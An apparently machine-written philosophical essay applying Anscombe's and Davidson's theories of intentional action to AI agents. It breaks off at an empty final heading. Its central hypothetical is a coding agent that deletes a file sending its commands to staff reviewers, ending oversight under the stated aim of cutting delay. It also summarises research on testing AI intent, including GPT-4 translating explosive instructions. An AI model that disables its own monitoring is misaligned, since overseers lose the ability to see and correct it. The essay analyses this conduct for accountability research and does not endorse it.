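# Describing an AI agent's actions and attributing intent, fault and responsibility

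## One action, several descriptions

The philosophy of action studies what an action is and what it takes to do something on purpose. One of its basic observations is that the same behaviour has many true descriptions. A woman who turns her key in a lock is also opening a door, letting in the cold and waking the dog, and perhaps she only meant to get indoors. We can't answer whether she did it on purpose until we specify which description we mean.

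The same difficulty comes up with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer by issuing commands. When an agent does damage, investigators want to know what it was doing, and the record of its commands may fit several answers, some innocent and some alarming. The philosophers who worked on the problem were thinking of human beings, and used examples involving planks, pumps and spilled coffee. Those examples apply to AI agents to some extent, and much of the current debate is about how far.

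### The plank and the pump

In *Intention*, the book that founded the modern philosophy of action, Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. She found it hard to define that sense without circularity. Someone who knocks a cup off a table may answer that he thought he saw a face at the window and jumped. His answer explains why he knocked the cup off but doesn't give a reason for doing it. Someone who killed a man and answers "He killed my father" does give a reason, although he too mentions only something in the past.

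The question "why?" can also fail to apply, depending on how the action is described. In a passage reprinted in the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention*, a man is sawing a plank. He is also sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks, and making a squeaky noise and a great deal of sawdust. He can say why he is sawing a plank, but if asked why he is sawing Smith's plank, he may reply that he was not aware he was doing that. This reply rejects the question, though it doesn't prove he was unaware, since he may be lying. Sawing Smith's plank is the same action as sawing the plank in front of him. One might regard the noise as a separate part of what is going on, which he has failed to notice, but Smith's ownership is a fact about the plank itself.

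The man's act is intentional under the description "sawing a plank" and unintentional under the description "sawing Smith's plank". The phrase "intentional under a description" means only that an act can be intentional when described one way and unintentional when described another, so acts can't simply be sorted into intentional and unintentional ones. The difference matters to Smith. If the man knew whose plank it was, he was damaging Smith's property on purpose. If he didn't, he made a mistake, perhaps a careless one, since he might have asked. The saw moves the same way in both cases. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) gives the example of Oedipus, who with one blow struck a man intentionally and struck his father unintentionally.

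In Anscombe's best-known case, which is more elaborate, a man is pumping water into the cistern of a house. Someone else has contaminated the source with a slow poison whose effects go unnoticed until it is too late for a cure. Party chiefs who control a great state and are exterminating the Jews live in the house with their families. The poisoner has told the pumper all this, and that he hopes better men will take over once the chiefs are dead. What the man at the pump is doing can be described in several ways. His arm is going up and down, his muscles are contracting, and his nerve fibres are producing certain substances. His arm casts a shadow on a rockery, and from one spot the shadow looks like a face. The pump is clicking out a rhythm. He is also pumping water, filling the cistern and poisoning the household.

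Asking "Why?" puts some of these descriptions in order. He is moving his arm because he is pumping, he is pumping to fill the cistern, and he is filling the cistern to poison the people who drink from it. Each answer describes the same act again and gives his intention in doing it under the previous description. Anscombe called this series the A–D order. Further answers can go beyond what he is doing now. He hopes to bring good men to power, but he is not yet bringing them to power, so that answer states only a further intention. The shadow and the rhythm are not part of the series. If asked why he was tapping out that rhythm, he would say he had not realised he was.

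Anscombe argued that the word "intentional" relates to a form of description of events, not to an extra feature that an act has at the time, such as a special inner event accompanying the pumping. She did think that people normally know what they are intentionally doing without watching themselves do it, and she called this practical knowledge.

Anscombe then complicated her example by supposing that the man knows about the poison but says that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job of pumping. This answer is not the kind that makes the poisoning intentional. Philosophers would say that he foresaw the deaths but did not intend them, because they were neither his end nor his means to it. This hardly acquits him, as he has knowingly sent poison into a house full of people. His answer also led Anscombe to ask whether a man can settle what his intentions are just by saying what they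 are.

Anscombe had already met this problem outside philosophy. In 1956 she opposed Oxford's proposal to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, because she held that he was guilty of mass murder. One college official defended Truman by protesting that a man is not responsible just because "his signature is at the foot of the order". Both sides agreed that he had signed it. But the deaths were his means of seeking Japan's surrender, so "killing the inhabitants" also described what he did intentionally, and Anscombe defined murder as the intentional killing of the innocent. Wiseman, in *The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Intention*, reads her book as a product of this dispute and the ones that followed it.

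### Does it matter how many acts there are?

On the view usually credited to Anscombe and Donald Davidson, the pumper did one thing that can be described in several ways. Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), which collects papers from 1963 onward, gives the example of a man who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler that someone is home. Davidson counted this as one action with four descriptions.

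Davidson's argument uses the example of a queen who kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. If the killing were a separate act from the movement of her hand, she would still have something to do after the movement. But she has nothing left to do, even though the poison has yet to take effect. Davidson thought people make this mistake because "killing" refers to a death, and they take the death to be part of the act when it is only part of the description. He concluded, "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature," and expected this to come as a shock. In a later note he conceded that the sentence is misleading out of context, since a man who moves the earth seems to have done more than move his body.

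Alvin Goldman took the opposing view in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970). Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum explain in *Action*, their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, that Goldman counts acts as the same only if they have all the same properties. Moving one's hands, pumping water and poisoning people are different properties, so the man at the pump performs at least three acts. A decent argument for this view is that the man moved his hands before he poisoned anyone, and by moving them he caused the poisoning. If the movement and the poisoning were one act, it seems that his moving his hands would have come before itself and caused itself, which is absurd.

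Defenders of the single-act view reply that words like "before" and "cause" are sensitive to how one describes the things they connect. They also reply that some true sentences merely sound absurd. For example, a man does marry his widow, though she was not a widow when he married her. They object that Goldman's view treats pumping, pumping at noon and pumping while smiling as three different properties, so a man who smiles as he pumps at noon has performed three pumpings. Anscombe compared this to supposing that the author of *David Copperfield* and the author of *Bleak House* must be two men. Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum regard the difficulties for Goldman as serious but think that the single-act view has odd consequences of its own, and they mention compromises, such as counting acts by the capacities that a person exercises in them.

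We can decide whether the sawyer is at fault without settling whether he performs one act or several. If he performs one, we ask whether he did it on purpose under the description "sawing Smith's plank". If he performs several, sawing Smith's plank is one of them, and we ask whether he did that one on purpose. Each description on the first view corresponds to an act on the second, and the same facts settle the matter: what he knew, what he was trying to do, and what he ought to have checked. Smith's complaint is equally strong either way. Davidson, who holds the first view, made the same point when he said that we extend responsibility to the consequences of an act without "saddling the agent with a new action".

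Anscombe may never have wanted to join the debate about which acts are identical. Wiseman warns against crediting her with the so-called Davidson-Anscombe thesis on that question. Anscombe said that her remark about one action having many descriptions "isn't a philosophical thesis at all", and she was reluctant to say what sort of entity an action is. The sawyer's case doesn't depend on such a theory. Speaking of one act with many descriptions is also shorter, and that is enough reason to do it.

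### What makes an act somebody's

In "Agency" (1971), Davidson asked what distinguishes the things people do from the things that happen to them, and tested his answer on spilled coffee. A man may spill his coffee on purpose. He may also mean to spill what is in his cup but believe it is tea. Spilling the coffee is then still his act, although he did not spill coffee intentionally. Or someone else may jiggle his hand and make him spill it, in which case he is not the agent, even if he says "I spilled it" when he apologises.

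The man who thinks his coffee is tea intentionally empties his cup, and that act is the same act as spilling the coffee, whereas the man whose hand is jiggled does nothing intentionally that ends in a spill. Davidson therefore counts an event as a person's act if there is at least one description under which he did it intentionally. Hamlet kills Polonius, though he means only to kill the man behind the arras. Similarly, a naval officer sinks the *Bismarck* even if he thinks he is torpedoing the *Tirpitz*, or if he presses the button thinking it will summon a steward. But if a wave throws him against the button, Davidson does not count him as the agent, even though the torpedo runs just the same.

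Mistakes pass the test because they are intentional under another description. Nobody can misread a sign on purpose, because to misread is to fail at what one was trying to do. But a person who misreads a sign is still reading it, and is doing that on purpose. The same is true of someone who miscalculates. So showing that an act was a mistake does not show that it wasn't the agent's act.

The test requires only one description under which the act was intentional, and that may not be the description anyone is complaining about. It also takes the notion of intention for granted. Davidson searched for a mark of agency that did not rely on intention and reported that he had not found one. The closest he came was what the philosopher Joel Feinberg had called the accordion effect. Once a person has done one thing, we can stretch the description to include what follows from it. If Jones swings a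 bat, the bat strikes a ball, and the ball breaks a window, we can say that Jones broke the window. We don't say that the bat broke the window, even though its movement caused the breakage.

A machine performs an act, then, only if what it does is intentional under at least one description. If so, its mistakes and side effects are its acts too. Otherwise, the machine is a tool, like a bat, and whoever was using it performed the act.

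### "Was doing" and "did"

People who investigate an accident usually ask what somebody *was doing*, which is a different question from what he did. Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum give the example of crossing a street. A woman can be crossing a street and never cross it, because she turns back or a car hits her. With some other verbs, such as "wave", being in the middle of the action implies having done it, since anyone who was waving has waved. This doesn't hold for verbs that describe an action with an end point, and linguists call the resulting puzzle the imperfective paradox.

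The woman was crossing the road even though she never reached the other side. Her first two paces from the kerb are consistent with crossing, stepping out to look for a bus, or going after a dropped glove, and no single movement of her legs settles which she was doing. Saying "she was crossing" treats those paces as part of a larger action that would have taken her to the far kerb if nothing had interfered. The outcome doesn't settle the description either, because a crowd may sweep a man across the road when he was only looking for his bus.

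The reasons people give also describe actions as in progress. The pumper says he *is moving* the lever because he *is pumping*, and *is pumping* because he *is poisoning* the household. If he said instead that he *has moved* the lever because he *has poisoned* them, it would sound, as Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum remark, as if he had promised to move the lever on condition that they died. Some philosophers conclude that actions are processes, which unfold and can speed up or break off, rather than completed events. Whether or not they are right, saying what someone "was doing" conveys more than a list of finished steps. An investigator who writes that someone "was evading" a guard is claiming more than the footprints show. The claim may be right, but the investigator should explain what makes it true.

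### A deletion

A language model is a program that has learned the patterns of a very large body of text and produces new text piece by piece. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, ordinary software executes it and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next command. An instance is one run of the model, with its own record and its own context (the text it has to work from). Many instances of one model can run at the same time. A log records the agent's surface behaviour, meaning its commands, its messages and their effects, with no purpose ascribed to them. Many models also write a passage before they act that reads like a person thinking the matter over. Researchers call this the chain of thought. "Stated reasoning" is a plainer name, and it leaves open whether the passage shows what produced the act.

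Suppose a company asks a coding agent to speed up a slow piece of software and remove whatever the software does not need. One file in the project sends a copy of every command the agent issues to a server where staff can review it, and each step has to wait for that server to respond. The agent opens the file, times the software, deletes the file and times the software again. It reports that everything now runs faster. After the deletion, staff can no longer see what the agent is doing. Later sections return to this hypothetical example.

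The agent may have been reducing delay or escaping oversight. Or it may have been following its instructions as it understood them, having decided that the monitoring file was one of the things the software did not need. These descriptions compete, but each fits everything in the log.

Nobody disputes that the agent deleted a file and that it ended the monitoring by doing so, just as the man at the light switch alerted the prowler by flipping it. "Ended the monitoring" is true whatever led the agent to run the command. "Was escaping oversight" is a different kind of claim because it describes the deletion as directed toward an outcome, just as "was crossing the road" describes two steps from the kerb as directed toward the other side.

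The rival descriptions also don't exclude one another as neatly as they seem to. Anscombe's question "Why?" gives one series that runs from deleting the file to cutting delay to following the instructions, and in that series two of the three descriptions are compatible. A different series runs from the same command to ending the monitoring to escaping oversight. A person could have both in mind at once and welcome the slow server as an excuse. If the agent's stated reasoning mentions only the delay, that seems to answer "Why?", but it may not settle what the agent intended, just as the pumper's answer that he was only doing his job may not settle what he intended.

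There are three main views about what makes one of these descriptions the right one. On the first, it depends on the agent's behaviour across many situations, so the agent was escaping oversight if, for example, it also removes monitoring that takes no time and leaves slow code alone when that code does no monitoring. On the second, it depends on the agent's own reasons, so the right description is of what the agent was trying to do by deleting the file. On the third, only people act and the program is their instrument, so the right description is of what someone did with it, whether that was the engineer who set the task or the company that let the agent run.

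## The view that behaviour across many situations fixes the description

According to interpretationism, a view in the philosophy of mind, the right description of the deletion is the one that best explains and predicts what the coding agent would do in every situation investigators could put it in, including those they never set up. One such situation is a project where somebody has already switched the monitoring off. On this view, there is no further fact about what the agent was trying to do beyond what that description captures.

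Interpretationists go further than the common-sense idea that behaviour is good evidence of purpose. They think a purpose is like a man's stinginess, which consists in how he behaves, or would behave, when the bill comes. Nobody expects to find stinginess anywhere else, whereas an infection is separate from the fever that is evidence of it, and a doctor could find it under a microscope.

### Dennett's stance and Davidson's interpreter

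Daniel Dennett, who did most to popularise the view, started from the ways people predict things. Someone who wants to know a chess computer's next move could trace the currents through its circuits, which Dennett called taking the physical stance. She could also take the design stance, reading the program and assuming that it works as designed. But it is much quicker to take the intentional stance and assume that the computer wants to win, knows the position and will pick a good move. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour this stance predicts well is, in words from 1981 that *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes, "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

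Dennett argued in "Real Patterns" (1991) that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description than a list of every detail. On this view, the computer's wish to win can be more than a convenient fiction. For example, a picture made of thousands of dots may show black and white stripes with some stray dots among them. If "ten stripes, with these exceptions" is shorter than the full list of dots, the stripes are real despite the exceptions. In an earlier essay, Dennett imagined Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders shares by telephone. They would still miss something if they didn't see that many other movements would have placed the same order. Similarly, the description "removing what slows the software" would apply whether the coding agent deleted the file, emptied it, or removed the line of code that loads it, while a list of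 its commands would differ in each case.

Donald Davidson reached a similar position by asking how anyone could come to understand a speaker of a wholly unknown language, a task he called radical interpretation. The interpreter knows neither what the speaker's words mean nor what the speaker believes, and needs to know one to work out the other. If a companion watches a two-masted boat called a ketch go by and admires the "yawl", he may have misjudged where the smaller mast stands, or he may use the word "yawl" for ketches. His remark fits both explanations, so the interpreter has to use his other remarks about boats to choose between them. Davidson argued that an interpreter can make progress only by assuming that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent, which is known as the principle of charity.

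The principle of charity matters just as much for interpreting actions, because anyone who is free to invent false beliefs can reconcile any aim with any log. The coding agent might have deleted the file to protect the monitoring, believing that this would make a stronger copy appear. The log is consistent with this explanation, but an interpretationist rejects it because it credits the agent with a strange belief that explains nothing else the agent does. Davidson only partly supports interpretationism, though, since he also held that a person's reason for acting must cause the act.

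### Do language models fit the view?

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied interpretationism to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). According to the view as they state it (quoted in Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, 2026), a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when one can predict its actions "sufficiently well" by supposing that it has them and acts rationally. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), point out that the view requires neither consciousness nor any particular internal mechanism, so very simple creatures could have beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more cautious and examine a model's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act.

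Smolin and Wilder tested whether a model's actions are predictable in this way in the case of belief. They gave models 500 cases in each of three fields. In the first, the model judged whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which one player secretly works against the rest, and judged whether a given player was the culprit. In the third, it predicted the results of social science experiments. For every case, the researchers asked for 16 different outputs, including probabilities, plain decisions and bets at stated odds. They then tried to explain all 16 with a single number, the model's supposed degree of belief.

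This worked well for the most capable models. When the researchers inferred the number from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others, the predictions ordered cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models did much worse. The strong models also remained predictable when the researchers applied the method to a field or a way of posing the choice that it had not been fitted to. For the results to be meaningful, Smolin and Wilder had to require that a stronger belief make the matching choice more likely. Without such limits, they note, a single number can encode any behaviour. This requirement is a statistical version of Davidson's charity, and it answers a common complaint that interpretationists can read a mind into anything. The experiment covers only belief and yes-or-no questions, so it leaves open whether a model's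 aims are equally orderly.

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that any system that predicts the next word must give incoherent probabilities, so a bookmaker could sell it a set of bets that lose money whatever happens. He argues that its preferences must also be circular, so that it would pay to swap A for B, B for C, and C for A again. If rationality had to be perfect, this would defeat the interpretationist case for language models. But people fail the same tests, as Smolin and Wilder observe of human probability judgements, and we still explain what people do by what they want. The standard of "sufficiently well" is vague, but it has to be loose enough to include people.

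### Taking the result away, or giving it for nothing

An investigator who accepts all this still needs to know which situations to look at. Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, proposed a test in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* (1990). Under this test, a person intended a result if they would have seen the act as a failure had the result not come about. If Anscombe's party chiefs had drunk only wine and lived, the poisoner who contaminated the water would have failed, but the man who was only doing his job at the pump would still have succeeded.

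Suppose the coding agent's project contains a second monitoring program, which adds no delay and keeps sending staff a copy of every command. Deleting the first program then succeeded if the agent was trying to reduce delay, but failed if it was trying to escape oversight. An interpretationist can't look inside the agent to find out which it was trying to do, but can look at what it does next. If it finds and removes the second program too, although this saves no time, the interpretationist can conclude that it was trying to escape oversight.

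In Duff's test, we imagine that the agent acts but the result doesn't follow. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) instead imagine that the result will happen whatever the agent does, and ask whether the agent would still have a reason to act. Alice waters her plants, but she wouldn't bother if they were going to grow anyway, so she waters them with the intention of making them grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay him regardless, but he would still want the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to get the money and merely foresaw the loss of the car. Lawyers call the first *direct intent*, and some of them also count almost certain side effects, like the loss of the car, as intended,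 which they call *indirect intent*. Ward and colleagues' definition covers only direct intent.

An agent intends whatever it uses as a means to its goal. For example, a robot that has to fetch coffee may acquire beans, work the espresso machine and resist attempts to switch it off. It intends all three, because it would skip any step that was going to happen without it. In judging the deletion, it is therefore important whether ending the monitoring was a means or a side effect. An agent could end the monitoring intentionally without caring about it, if it did so as a means to something else.

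### The formal definition

The full definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* uses a causal model, a diagram of which things affect which. The agent follows a policy, π, a rule that settles what it does given what it observes. O stands for the outcomes we are asking about. A setting, e, is one way for all the chance events to turn out. The agent intentionally causes O in e by following π if three conditions hold:

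1. There is a set of outcomes, Y, that includes O, and for each outcome in Y there is a set of settings in which we will guarantee it. W is the collection of these sets, and e belongs to the ones for O.
2. Among the policies the agent could have followed instead, there is at least one, π′, for which

   EU(π) ≤ EU(π′ with Y guaranteed in W).

3. No smaller choice of Y, or of the settings in W, would satisfy that inequality.

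EU is expected utility, the value the agent puts on the outcome, averaged over the settings and weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. The left side is the expected utility of the policy the agent actually follows, π. The right side is the expected utility of the alternative, π′, if the outcomes in Y still turned out as they would have under π. When the right side is at least as large, getting Y was the reason for preferring π to π′. The third condition excludes side effects, since without it one could add Alice's car to the insurance money and call the pair intended.

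Three versions of the coding agent, with invented utilities, illustrate this. In the table, "monitoring off" means that staff have stopped collecting the copies but each step still waits for the server.

| What the agent values | Deletes the file | Leaves it, speed guaranteed | Leaves it, monitoring off | Leaves it, both guaranteed | What it intends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (8) | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | Speed |
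| Being unwatched (8) | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | End of monitoring |
| Speed (8) and being unwatched (8) | 16 | 8 | 8 | 16 | Both |

The agent that values only speed has no reason to delete the file if the speed is guaranteed anyway, so it intends the speed. Guaranteeing both the speed and the end of the monitoring would also make leaving the file as good as deleting it, but that guarantees more than is needed, so the end of the monitoring is a side effect. The agent that values both outcomes would still have a reason to delete the file if only one were guaranteed, so it intends both. The definition therefore allows for the employee who welcomes the slow server as an excuse.

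The table depends on how the outcomes are divided, which the formula doesn't specify. The deletion speeds things up by stopping the file from sending copies, so even the agent that values only speed intends to stop the copies, as a means. Whoever draws the diagram must decide whether "the copies stop" and "staff can no longer see" are one outcome or two. If they are one, all three agents intend to end the oversight. This is the sawyer's difficulty with Smith's plank again, now within the causal model, and only knowledge of what the agent itself distinguishes can settle it. Ward and colleagues recognise that intention depends on beliefs. In their example, Louis plans to murder his uncle, but on the way there he loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Although Louis wanted to kill his uncle, he did not do so intentionally.

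### Testing real systems

Nobody can read a model's utilities from its code, so Ward and colleagues also define intent by behaviour. An agent intended an outcome if it changes what it does when an experimenter guarantees that outcome in its surroundings. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that always chooses the best available policy, however its surroundings change, and switches policy only when it gains by switching. Real systems meet these conditions at most approximately.

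They apply it first to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. In the standard training levels, the coin is always at the far right. When researchers place a coin in front of an agent trained on these levels, the agent ignores it and runs on to the end, so the coin alone can't have been its reason for running. An agent trained on levels with coins in many places does change course. Before the move to new levels, both agents would have looked like coin collectors.

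Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, it told him to chew the aspirin. By the behavioural test, it had intended to get him to seek help. Another user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and it did. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped helping once he had the knowledge.

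Ward and colleagues offer two explanations for this result. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with explosives until the user named them, in which case it was in Louis's position and the test gives the wrong answer. Or it may have understood the text all along but weighed helpfulness against harm differently once the user mentioned explosives, in which case the teaching may have been intentional. Either way, the added sentence changed more than the outcome it was supposed to guarantee. An interpretationist would want further runs, starting with one in which the user names the explosive without claiming to know the recipe. If GPT-4 still refuses, the refusal did not depend on the user's claim to know it.

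### A score for intention

Other researchers have tried to put a number on intention. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis, compares what an agent does with the most and the least it could have done to bring an outcome about. Let P be the probability of the outcome under the agent's own policy, and let Pmin and Pmax be the lowest and highest probabilities under any policy that is fair to compare with it. Then

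intention quotient = (P − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin).

He calls the denominator, Pmax − Pmin, *agency*. It measures how much the agent could affect the outcome, and so how much weight the quotient deserves. Suppose the coding agent works on many projects, and the outcome in question is that monitoring ends. The policy that best preserves monitoring still loses it in 2 per cent of cases, through accidents. The policy that most reliably ends it succeeds in 60 per cent, because in the other cases the agent lacks permission to delete the file. The actual agent ends it in 45 per cent. Its quotient is (0.45 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02), or 0.43/0.58, which is about 0.74, and its agency is 0.58.

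Whether 0.74 is damning depends on the chosen thresholds. In his case study, Cano Córdoba required a quotient of at least 0.75 and agency of at least 0.5, and called these figures arbitrary but reasonable. He simulated a car that hits a pedestrian on a wet road, with a parked truck blocking the view, and programmed the driver to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. For the accident alone, the quotient was 0.73 but the agency was only 0.18, too little for a verdict. So he varied the road, the truck and the pedestrian's caution, and averaged the quotients, giving more weight to moments when the driver had more control. After 20 variations, the driver scored 0.86. A cautious driver scored 0.14. A driver that paid no attention to pedestrians scored 0.53, and he reached no verdict on it after a hundred scenarios. These scores match how he built the three drivers, which is encouraging, but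 probabilities are much easier to calculate on a small simulated street than in a company's computer network.

Unlike Ward's definition, the quotient can't separate an intended result from a foreseen one, because it depends only on how likely the agent makes an outcome. Nothing else Bob could do would make the loss of Alice's car more likely than his fire does, so he scores close to 1 for destroying it. The coding agent that wants only speed could likewise score 0.74 for ending the monitoring, if monitoring files are usually slow.

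The quotient also cannot distinguish a wrong aim from a wrong belief. Cano Córdoba's example is a car whose camera reads the speed limit "30" as "80". It accelerates to 80 in every 30 zone and gets the same score as a car that speeds there on purpose. He defends this result because the two cars are equally dangerous to everyone else on the road, and he claims only that his measure gives *evidence* of intention. That is a good defence for deciding whether to take the car off the road, but a weaker one for explaining what the car was doing. An interpretationist can also consider that the car obeys every other limit and drives at exactly 80 in 30 zones. This is what we would expect if the car misreads 30 as 80 and keeps to the limit, whereas an intention to speed would not explain why it speeds only in 30 zones. If the coding agent had mistaken the monitoring file for leftover test code, an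 investigator would look for the same kind of pattern, perhaps by testing whether the agent acts differently when the file has a clearer name.

In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose rating how far a whole system behaves like an intentional actor. Evaluators would score it from 0 to 4 on five qualities: purpose, foresight, volition (starting things without a prompt), commitment over time, and coherence. Chiappetta and Mahari call the average the system's "functional intentionality" and recommend closer human supervision for systems with higher averages. They report no measurements, only an estimated score of about 3.0 for a hypothetical assistant that drafts contracts. They acknowledge that nobody has checked whether different evaluators would agree. Because all five qualities count equally, a system with full marks on four and no foresight would average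 3.2 and rank above the contract assistant. Even a reliable score would not settle whether the agent that made the deletion meant to end the monitoring, since a highly purposeful agent can still do that by accident.

### The giant look-up table

Ned Block put the best-known objection in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981). He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whenever someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would talk like an intelligent person, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. The argument also applies to aims. A table could list, for every possible history of a project, the command that an agent bent on escaping oversight would issue. A machine using this table would delete the monitoring file, track down the second program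 and leave alone slow code that does no monitoring. It would pass every behavioural test for the aim of escaping oversight. But it only finds a row and prints what is there, and it seems absurd to say that it is trying to escape anything.

Dennett replied that no such machine could exist. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>400</sup> possible histories of only 100 words, while the observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Anything that actually behaves so flexibly must therefore use a more compact method. This is a fair point about existing AI agents, which respond sensibly to inputs that nobody stored, but it doesn't answer the objection. Interpretationists make a claim about what having an aim *is*, and an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute such a claim.

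Interpretationists can instead accept that the table has aims. Anyone sharing a computer network with it would be foolish not to treat it as an agent escaping oversight. But someone or something first had to work out what to put in the rows, and Block would say that the aims belong to that person or thing, as the wit in a recorded joke belongs to the comedian. An interpretationist who agrees, and adds that the behaviour must come about in the right way, has conceded that the description depends on a fact beyond behaviour.

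Some real programs choose actions in a way that resembles looking them up. In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2025) discuss agents that learn by trial and error without forming a model of the world. After training, such an agent takes the action that its fixed policy assigns to the current situation. Ashton and Franklin argue that it can still act with intent, since people do many things on purpose from habit, without planning. They cite Duff's definition of acting with intent, under which a person wants a result, believes that the act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. This definition doesn't require planning, but it does require the belief to bring about the act. Block's objection puts in doubt whether a fixed policy contains anything that could count as a belief and play that role.

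I think Block's case shows that "no further fact" is too strong as it stands. Most of the interpretationist's method still works, because no AI agent in use is a lookup table of all possible histories.

### Descriptions that never come apart

Suppose that "reducing delay" and "escaping oversight" both fit everything the coding agent has done and everything it would do in any situation. Critics say that one description could still be true and the other false. Interpretationists answer that no fact would then make one true and the other false. Davidson compared the choice between equally good interpretations to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, which record the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett went further in "Real Patterns", allowing that two interpretations might attribute different beliefs to someone, and even sometimes make different predictions, yet do equally well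 overall, with no deeper fact to settle which was right.

The answer is easier to accept because it applies only if the two descriptions agree in every situation anyone could devise, including the monitoring program that takes no time and the slow code that monitors nothing. Agreement on the existing log, or in ten further runs, isn't enough. In practice, an investigator who can't choose between the descriptions has probably not looked at enough situations, and shouldn't conclude that there is nothing to find. If the descriptions did agree everywhere, staff deciding whether to let the agent run again could ignore the difference, because they would expect the same behaviour either way.

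But people care about motives for reasons other than prediction. A widow may want to know whether her husband married her for her money, even though he treated her well for forty years and would have done so whatever happened to the money. She isn't trying to predict what he will do. An interpretationist has to tell her that her question has no answer if his conduct would have been the same in every possible circumstance.

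## The view that the agent's own reasons fix the description

On a rival view, the widow's question has an answer even if no test could reveal it. Her husband married her for her money if that was his reason, and his forty years of kindness are only evidence about his reason. Likewise, the coding agent was escaping oversight if that was its reason for deleting the file. If it deleted the file only to save time, it wasn't escaping oversight, even if both descriptions lead us to expect the same behaviour from now on.

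Anscombe and Davidson both connected acting intentionally with acting for reasons, but they disagreed about how. Anscombe focused on what the agent knows about its own act and can say when asked why it is doing it, while Davidson focused on the reason that caused the act. For people, the two usually agree. A woman filling a kettle knows that she is making tea, and her wish for tea caused her to fill it. For a language model, they may differ, because the explanation it gives for a command may have had little to do with producing that command.

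### Knowing without looking

Anscombe thought that people have practical knowledge of what they are doing intentionally, and that this knowledge rests on neither observation nor inference. For example, you can know what you are writing on a blackboard without looking, though you would have to look to know what someone else was writing. People also know where their limbs are without observing them, so practical knowledge must have some other distinguishing feature. Anscombe added, in a phrase from Aquinas, that it is "the cause of what it understands". Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum explain that the agent's understanding makes the act the kind of act it is. The man at the pump is filling the cistern intentionally only if he understands himself to be filling it. Scholars disagree about whether Anscombe also thought that this understanding brings about the movement.

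The question "Why?" matters so much in Anscombe's book because the answers give the descriptions under which the agent understands what he is doing. Aucouturier (2022), in *Human action*, stresses that Anscombe did not mean the question as a test for distinguishing actions from other events. Anscombe compared it to asking "What does it say?" about chalk marks on a blackboard. We ask that only of marks we take for writing, and nobody could describe a mark as a word if words had no meanings. In the same way, nobody could describe a movement as an intentional action if people never gave reasons for what they do. A particular intentional act may still lack a reason, as when someone who is doodling answers "No particular reason".

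This view doesn't restrict intention to creatures that can talk. Anscombe discussed a cat waiting at a mousehole, and Aucouturier takes the question "Why?" to apply to animals too, though we have to answer it for them. An AI agent, by contrast, answers at once and at length, and we have to decide whether its answer expresses an intention.

The same words can express an intention or merely report a fact. A student who says "I am going to fail in this exam" may be estimating his chances, in which case a friend can reassure him that he has worked hard. Or he may mean to fail, perhaps to spite his parents, in which case the friend should ask him why. Melamed (2020), in *Anscombe and the Unity of Intention*, adds that a person can report on what he is doing as though he were watching someone else, as when he notices that he is sliding on ice, and calls this "self-alienated knowledge". Such a report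 may be true, but it doesn't answer Anscombe's question, since it only ascribes an intention from outside. When a coding agent writes "I am going to delete this file", the sentence might express an intention or forecast what text will come next.

Anscombe's requirement that people know what they are intentionally doing is controversial even for humans. Davidson imagined a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies and has no confidence that the bottom sheets are legible. Davidson argued that if all ten come out, the man has made ten copies intentionally without knowing he was doing so. Anscombe's defenders reply that if he can check the sheets and write out any that failed, he does know that he is making ten copies, just as a woman can know she is crossing a road before she reaches the other side. If he has only one attempt, they say, his success depends too much on luck to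 count as intentional.

Another case, from the philosopher John Schwenkler, is harder to answer. A poisoner pumps water into one of several cisterns, knowing that some leak but not which. His cistern happens to be sound, so he is filling it, and he is doing so intentionally, but he can say only that he thinks he is filling it. Davidson required less than Anscombe did, only that an agent know what it is doing under at least one description under which the act is intentional. On this view, the coding agent could be intentionally removing every copy of the monitoring file while unsure that it had found them all, provided it knew it was deleting files.

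### The shopper and the detective

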